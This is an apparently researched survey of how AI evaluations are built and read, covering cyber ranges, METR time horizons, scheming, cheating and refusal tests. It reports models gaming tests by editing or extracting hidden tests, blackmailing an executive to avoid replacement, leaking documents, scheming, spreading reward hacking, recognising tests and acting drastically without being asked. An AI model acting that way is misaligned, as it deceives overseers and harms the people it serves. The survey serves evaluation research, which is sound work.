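OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon exceeded what some of the existing tests could measure. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%. A test that is too easy can also underestimate a model, because it can't distinguish between abilities beyond its maximum score. On Irregular's harder FrontierCyber tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*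 gives neither a token budget nor a description of the harness, so outsiders can't tell how much higher either model could score.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route into the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results, all with cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

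| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. In Incalmo, human designers supplied the specialised tools. A harness with few ready-made tools may therefore hold back the newest models much less than it did earlier ones, if they have enough time and tokens to build the tools they need.

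AISI's caveats suggest that its test could have either underestimated or overestimated the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt. But a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The range also had no security team responding to the attack. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can take over such a network from inside, but they don't show how often the models could break in from outside or avoid being caught. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

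OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework, and AISI says its results support that rating. The public version has tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested, while approved security users can get a version that refuses fewer requests. The Zero Energy score is therefore the right kind of evidence for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, but testing whether the safeguards work requires running the model with them on.

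## Tests of autonomous work: METR's time horizons and AI research tasks

AISI's estimate that the best models can complete 14-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability is a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025 and applies it mostly to software work that an agent does from start to finish without human help.

### How METR measures a time horizon

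METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the first step is to find out how long each task takes people. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

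METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In a simple notation:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 1-hour tasks, 50% on 4-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

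The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

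### What the agent is given

METR chooses a harness for each model by trying it on a small development set of tasks and fixing any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. This keeps the tuning separate from most of the reported results, as the International Network's guidance recommends.

Most published horizons come from two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action.

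Each run has a token limit and a time limit. In tests that METR described in February 2026, the token limit was 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The harness sent the agent messages showing how much of its budget it had used. Without these messages, an agent could stop early with most of its tokens unused, or run out before submitting anything.

The format of a submitted answer can also affect scores. In the same tests, METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by reading transcripts of tasks where one harness did much worse than another, and it rescored the runs. Without that correction, the measured time horizon would have been shorter.

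### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, so some readers suspected that METR's simpler harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, were holding models back. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code also lets the model start subagents to search code or plan.

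METR tested one model from each company in the company's own harness and in one of METR's. To estimate the uncertainty, it used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the horizons each time:

| Model | METR's harness | Company's harness | Samples in which the company's harness won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

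For Opus 4.5, the two harnesses are almost exactly tied. For GPT-5, Triframe came out ahead more often, but the difference isn't statistically significant. These percentages show how consistently one harness came out ahead, not by how much. METR's horizon estimates are imprecise, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of, say, 20%.

A shortage of tokens probably didn't limit Claude Code's performance. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, a preliminary measurement of its time horizon barely changed.

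Another explanation, suggested by the transcripts, is that Codex and Claude Code are mostly for people who check on the agent as it works, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help to a nonexistent user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also thinks its versions of the two products could do moderately better with small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early.

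The comparison may slightly favour METR's harnesses. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each company's product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for that model. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version made for coding that might work much better in Codex. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice GPT-5's time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be large.

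All four harnesses are general-purpose and let the model run commands, read the results and keep going with a large budget. The null result is decent evidence that longer prompts and to-do lists added little to this loop for these two models, much as Liu and Han found when they swapped mature coding harnesses. None of the four discards the model's reasoning, as in ARC-AGI-3, or does part of the task, as Incalmo does, so the result doesn't show what effect those differences would have.

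METR had seen modest returns from work on harnesses before, in a 2024 study of post-training enhancements (improvements made after a model's main training). The study compared versions of GPT-4 on METR's agent tasks. OpenAI's further training raised performance by about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements to prompts and tools raised it by less, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. Those models could barely work as agents, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

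### How to count runs that cheat

An agent with a command line may be able to access the scorer or its files. METR therefore uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the flagged runs. It usually counts a cheating run as a failure.

For most models this makes little difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in ReAct. In one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

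| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its actions are the same in every row. The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, so a few runs can determine where the curve crosses 50%.

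A made-up example shows how the treatment of cheating runs can change the time horizon. Suppose an agent makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 20 honest successes, 15 honest failures and 25 cheating runs. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are excluded and 75% if they count as successes. With *β* equal to 1, these attempts alone would put the horizon at 8, 21 or 48 hours, respectively.

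Each method assumes something about what the agent could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who needs working software, but it may understate capability, since the agent might have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that they would have gone like the honest ones, which is doubtful if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, excluding them also left several long tasks with no data. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can pass the test by any means.

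The cleanest solution is to close the loophole and rerun the task. When METR released a new version of its task suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on, but Sol evidently found others. METR adds that the harness's prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Even the 11.3-hour estimate may therefore depend partly on the harness.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

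### How precise the horizons are

Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. In late 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of the estimates of how long they take humans are guesses.

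Statistical choices also affect the estimated horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single estimate.

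Equal ratios on this scale aren't equal gains, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a curve that can bend to follow the data and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A harness that doubles a weak model's horizon may have added less than one that doubles a stronger model's horizon.

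METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added much longer tasks. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

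### RE-Bench: one long attempt or many short ones

Much AI research is that kind of work, but the early tests of it gave agents a score to aim at. METR released RE-Bench in 2024 and later included it in its time-horizon suite. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. The developers compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

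With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The evaluators could divide an agent's total time, such as 32 hours, into many short attempts and keep the best result. That suited the models of 2024, which made quick progress and then got stuck. If a half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of producing a good solution, sixteen independent attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one. A single eight-hour attempt by the same agent might do much worse. The experts' 32 hours also combined separate attempts, but each lasted eight hours.

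Keeping the best attempt is fair when a task has a reliable score, because the agent's user could do the same. Without a score, somebody has to read sixteen solutions and recognise the good one.

The harness also affected the results. RE-Bench used Modular, a simple loop much like ReAct, and AIDE, which writes many versions of a program and keeps improving the promising ones. AIDE helped OpenAI's o1-preview but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator who used only Modular would have underestimated o1-preview and, at some time limits, how well agents compared with people.

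### Can an agent rediscover a research result?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is closer to real research. The agent has to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that the agent's model has never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, so they could not look up the answer.

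On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

As with METR's horizons, the scores depend on which gains the evaluators accept. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch AI excluded these gains, but an automatic scorer that accepted the best result would have counted them as progress for both models.

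The agents may have failed because they lacked good ideas, couldn't carry them out, had too little computing time, or had an unsuitable harness. Epoch AI narrowed down the causes by testing models that already knew the method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and Fable 5 received its text in a separate experiment. None of the three models matched SDPO's published result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

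If even an agent with the right method falls short, the cause could be the model's skill at running experiments or the conditions it worked under, and the experiment doesn't separate these remaining causes. Testing a human researcher in the same sandbox with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would help to distinguish them, as would a run with twice the computing time, similar to the extra tokens METR gave Claude Code. The 15% is a result for Sol in one set-up on one research problem. It is good evidence that the agent couldn't do this unaided, but much weaker evidence about what Sol could do in a different harness, such as one where a second model checks for repeated runs.

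### Research that only an expert can grade

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human graders instead of an automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had those papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both results.

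Because the papers are unpublished, a model can't have learned the answers from its training data. An agent also can't pass by tampering with a scoring program. But authors grading work on a question they have already answered may undervalue a different approach, and two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail.

The agents finished the engineering, so their basic tools, permissions and computing power must have been adequate for that part. This makes a broken interface an unlikely cause of the failure and poor research judgment a more likely one.

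Other features of a harness could still matter over six days. An agent may lose the reason for an early decision when the harness summarises its history, or keep following a bad plan because nothing prompts it to reconsider. Opus 4.5 did the latter in Claude Code on a much shorter task. To distinguish these problems from poor judgment, evaluators could run the same model on the same questions with a different memory system or a critic that reviews the plan each day. If neither helped, there would be a much stronger case that the model itself was the obstacle.

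A model that fails to work alone can still be useful for research. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave researchers eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script and randomly assigned each of them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The researchers could supply the direction and notice a bad plan, which an autonomous agent has to do for itself. No one in the study worked without AI, so it measures only Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6.

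## Scheming and cheating tests: what the agent can do and what it is shown

METR came across GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating while measuring something else. Other evaluators deliberately measure misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that the agent's users wouldn't approve of). The interface affects these tests of propensity differently from tests of capability.

Better elicitation brings a capability score closer to the model's best, but a propensity test has no best score to approach. Adding or removing an action changes the choice the agent faces. The agent also responds to cues in the scenario, including the names of its tools and messages from colleagues.

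Suppose an agent notices a loophole in half of its runs and exploits it in a fifth of those, giving a cheating rate of 10%. If a new error message makes the loophole obvious in every run, the rate doubles to 20%, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat.

### Removing a way to cheat, or adding a way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. The instructions tell agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. An agent that follows these instructions always fails the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

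GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks when it could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited the tests. Other models cheated in more varied ways, some of which were still possible with read-only tests.

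Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents ask for human help, which ended the run. Normally, their harness reported the failed tests and asked for another submission, up to ten in all. With this added action, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Such a sharp drop in misbehaviour after a small interface change has two possible explanations. The behaviour may be fragile, meaning the model rarely does it outside a narrow set of conditions, or the model may have a stable tendency that one interface exposes and the other hides. Hiding the tests fits the second explanation, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't see. Letting the agent ask for help left every way of cheating in place, so the resulting drop is better evidence that cheating by GPT-5 and o3 was fragile. Much of it apparently depended on a harness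 that kept rejecting honest work.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-5 cheated, more on a set of shorter programming problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. On the shorter problems, it cheated 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test, and 92% with a loose one. On the SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% and 66%.

### The name of a tool

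*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tools for the same job, one safe and one harmful. The scenarios involved cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that spread or protect themselves. The instructions named the harmful tool, described the damage it would do and forbade its use. The safe tool always returned an error, and the harness then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines or lost revenue. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point.

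The researchers also gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
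| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

o4-mini used the harmful tool half as often as o3-mini with the alarming names, but more often than o3-mini with the harmless ones. An evaluator could therefore reverse the order of these two models by relabelling a tool. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models react to alarming words more than to consequences. The models said more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the results.

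The overall rates are harder to interpret. The safe tool never works, so the agent can finish the job only by doing harm. If it gives up, the harness sends the next message. An agent with a 5% chance of doing harm at each of the 13 stages (the start and the 12 messages) would have a 49% chance of doing harm at some point (1 − 0.95¹³). The same agent would have a lower rate in a test with fewer messages.

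### Blackmail by email

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 used an email program through screenshots and a virtual mouse. This was too cumbersome for hundreds of runs, so the main experiments supplied the emails as structured text. The agent could send emails without human approval.

In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that day. Anthropic deliberately narrowed the agent's choices. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also repeatedly revised the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave.

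It then varied the agent's motive. In some versions the agent faced replacement, in some it had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and in some it had both. A second scene offered a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company. Each figure comes from 100 runs:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
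|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the models had neither motive, none blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents, in a single run. This is good evidence that the motives caused the behaviour within these scenes. But the effect of each motive depended heavily on the model. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.1 only with the threat of replacement would have found no blackmail.

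Anthropic also added a notice asking Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Opus 4 called the situation real in 21.4% of 500 runs and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

Based on those figures, the overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict. Without the notice, Opus 4's rate under threat of replacement was at least 86%. Raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. The gap between "real" and "test" runs is weaker evidence about what the model believed, because Anthropic didn't assign those beliefs at random, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

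Critics can fairly call the scene contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. It says real workplaces offer more options, and that placing the affair next to the shutdown plan may have nudged models into using it by implying that it would matter. It had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. But it argues that more realistic tests might find higher rates, because models misbehaved more when they said the scene was real.

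This answers the suspicion that the models were only playing along with a test, but not the objection about narrowed choices. An agent could fully believe the scene was real and still choose blackmail only because every other option seemed unavailable. The experiments show that these models could choose serious harm under such conditions, but they don't estimate how often an email assistant would do so in ordinary work.

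### Changing one part of the scene at a time

Evaluators often have to adjust a scenario before the agent misbehaves, and this can mislead them about the cause of the misbehaviour. Suppose they write a scenario in which the agent faces shutdown, and revise it until the agent misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the agent misbehaves less often. The threat may have caused the misbehaviour, but the evaluators had also tuned every other detail to work with the threat in place, so almost any change might have lowered the rate.

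Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to avoid this trap. The team, from AISI, built 11 environments with 12 features that it could vary independently, such as threats to the agent, oversight, and the amount of irrelevant text. At first the researchers saw almost no misbehaviour and had to adjust the environments too, but they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They then collected nearly 629,000 runs from 23 models and fitted this equation:

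odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here *b* sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%.

Giving the agent a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where the effect was clear. An effect this consistent across so many models and environments is unlikely to be caused by one interface. Changing whether people would review the agent's actions, or whether misbehaving would achieve anything, made little consistent difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions.

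Irrelevant text made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less, so the number of filler emails in an inbox could change which company's models look safer.

The results also depend on what evaluators count as misbehaviour. In one environment, an employee asks the agent to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification first when their goals conflicted with the user's. The test counted this as misbehaviour because the email didn't go out in time, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the models may have asked for benign reasons.

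*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach on 400 scenarios but kept the tools fixed. It varied the agent's long-term goal, the pressure on it, hints about how to scheme, and what it believed about monitoring. With all four factors switched off, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. A goal alone raised this to between 74% and 81% in the four models with published figures, while pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. With detailed hints, o1 schemed in 98% of scenarios. An agent given a plan needs less ingenuity to scheme, so that figure partly measures capability.

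These rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed when it had a goal and a hint. Their automatic judge also seems to flag too many runs. Against human labels, they report 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that people also considered scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that the judge flagged). These numbers are possible together only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people did not consider scheming. The large effect of a goal is more believable than any single rate, although a judge that flags too many runs could exaggerate that too.

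### Seeing a teammate cheat

Most of these tests involve only one agent, but in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a record of their teammates' work. The tasks were programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could read and write files, run the tests and submit their code. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

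The shared record was a file containing teammates' code. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it labelled a successful cheat as accepted. These are results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the 17 experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
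|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout. A sentence about acceptance was enough to make cheating common instead of rare, even when agents had no cheat to copy. The first teams' instructions also included that sentence, which explains why a third of their agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

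Luna's baseline cheating rate differed between experiments, however. In a later experiment, Luna cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheats and 96% when it contained one. The increase was large in both experiments, but an evaluator who saw only the later one would not conclude that Luna rarely cheats.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the record may show the agent a method that works. The evidence supports both. Changing only the label had a large effect, which suggests the label acts as permission. But when Vaid removed the labels and left the rest of the record unchanged, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 before, so a working example seems to matter a great deal even without a label.

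Cheating carried over to new problems mainly when the agent kept its conversation history. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. A harness that resets the context could make the same model look much less prone to repeated cheating.

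Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less when the teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted by the harness. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat had that label, compared with 20% if it had no label.

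Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test. So the record didn't force agents to cheat, and the difference between Opus and Luna in the same scene came from the models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on a similar check, and found that in most of its environments at least one model rarely exploited the loophole. It reports that more reasoning effort led to more exploits, so a model's cheating rate can also depend on its reasoning budget.

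Every task in Vaid's study was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that a team's record can change an agent's behaviour. They don't show how often a first cheat would appear in real teams, or whether other kinds of misbehaviour would spread the same way.

### Signs that the scene is a test

Models can recognise a test from its format, from remembering a well-known benchmark, or by working out from the context what is being measured, according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). The interface can supply all three kinds of clue, and a broken tool may be one such clue. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 agent runs for signs that the model suspected a test, and the clear cases were mostly runs in which Gemini Pro found the permitted route blocked.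 *PropensityBench* blocks the safe route in every scenario, so it may give models the same clue.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how easily models can tell tests from real use. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates its users and software while another model acts in it. They showed the tested model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

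In coding scenes, the researchers tried placing the tested model in a real product's harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that product's instructions and tool descriptions. This is how often each model rated the audit as more realistic:

| Model | Ordinary audit | Audit in a real coding harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
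| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

With the real harness, Sonnet 4.6 recognised fewer audits, but the other models still recognised nearly all of them. Something besides the tools and instructions must have revealed that the scenes were tests. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked to compare two transcripts may not be considering whether it is being tested while it works. Counting only the runs where a model mentions a test would understate the problem, because a model can notice a test without saying so.

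Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor revise each move using the tested model's criticism of what looked artificial. The audits became more realistic, and misbehaviour scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it couldn't reach anyone at the company. In the more realistic scenes it could reach someone, so it raised its concerns internally. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but often went along when the harm built up gradually within routine work. Making the scenes more realistic therefore changed what might lead a model to misbehave, as well as the clues that it was being tested. The revised audits also strayed further from their assigned subjects, so test recognition can't account for the whole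 change in behaviour.

*SayDo* (November 2026) is a benchmark in which models control simulated robots. In the hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of runs when they gave a single answer, but in only 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the world was simulated, even though the camera images didn't look like photographs. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs.

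If suspicion makes models more careful, such tests will underestimate how often they act unsafely in real use. But the most obviously dangerous scenes may look like tests and also make a model cautious, which would produce the same gap even if suspicion had no effect. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one run, a model recognised a simulated test, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it despite its safety concerns.

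Evaluators can also use a real setting instead of inventing one. *AutoHoney* plants opportunities for sabotage and other scheming in real software projects. These opportunities are still artificial, and a model may recognise that they were planted if they look out of place in the project.

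## Refusal tests: the same harmful request in chat and through tools

In most tests of scheming and cheating, the agent has an ordinary task and evaluators watch for misbehaviour. In a refusal test, the user asks for something harmful, such as a defamatory post about a politician, and evaluators check whether the model declines. Most refusal tests use chat, where the model can only write the post. An agent with a browser can also publish it, so evaluators need to know whether a model that refuses in chat still refuses with tools.

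### Why an agent might refuse less

One possible reason is that developers mostly use short chat messages to train models to refuse harmful requests. That training may not generalize to a request that arrives among tool descriptions and web pages.

A harmful task can also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. In click fraud, someone with no interest in a product repeatedly clicks on an advertisement for it. Each click is ordinary, and a harness that prompts the model only for the next action may draw its attention to the click instead of the fraud.

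Long observations may have a similar effect. After the agent has read several web pages, the user's request and any safety rule in the instructions are a small part of the context.

Finally, the format may leave no natural place to refuse. In chat, "I can't help with that" is a complete answer, but an agent harness is built to receive an action and may prompt the model again if it declines. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for help greatly reduced cheating by some models in *ImpossibleBench*, and a clear way to decline might help here too.

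### BrowserART and AgentHarm

The first direct comparisons used models from 2024. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests, each with one version for chat and another for a browser agent. The agents worked mostly on imitation websites and read each page as an accessibility tree.

GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67%, and the other six agents attempted between 10% (Llama 3.1) and 25% (Gemini 1.5). Compliance rates for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus changed least between chat and browser.

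Kumar and colleagues also tested two of the possible causes separately. Giving the models dummy tools in chat, such as one for sending email, left their refusals about as strong. Putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each request weakened only Gemini's refusals. So neither tools nor length alone explains the gap. However, an unrelated article is a poor substitute for a browsing session, which is full of relevant pages and the agent's own past actions. The researchers suspect that refusal training covers too few long, agent-like situations, but they didn't test this.

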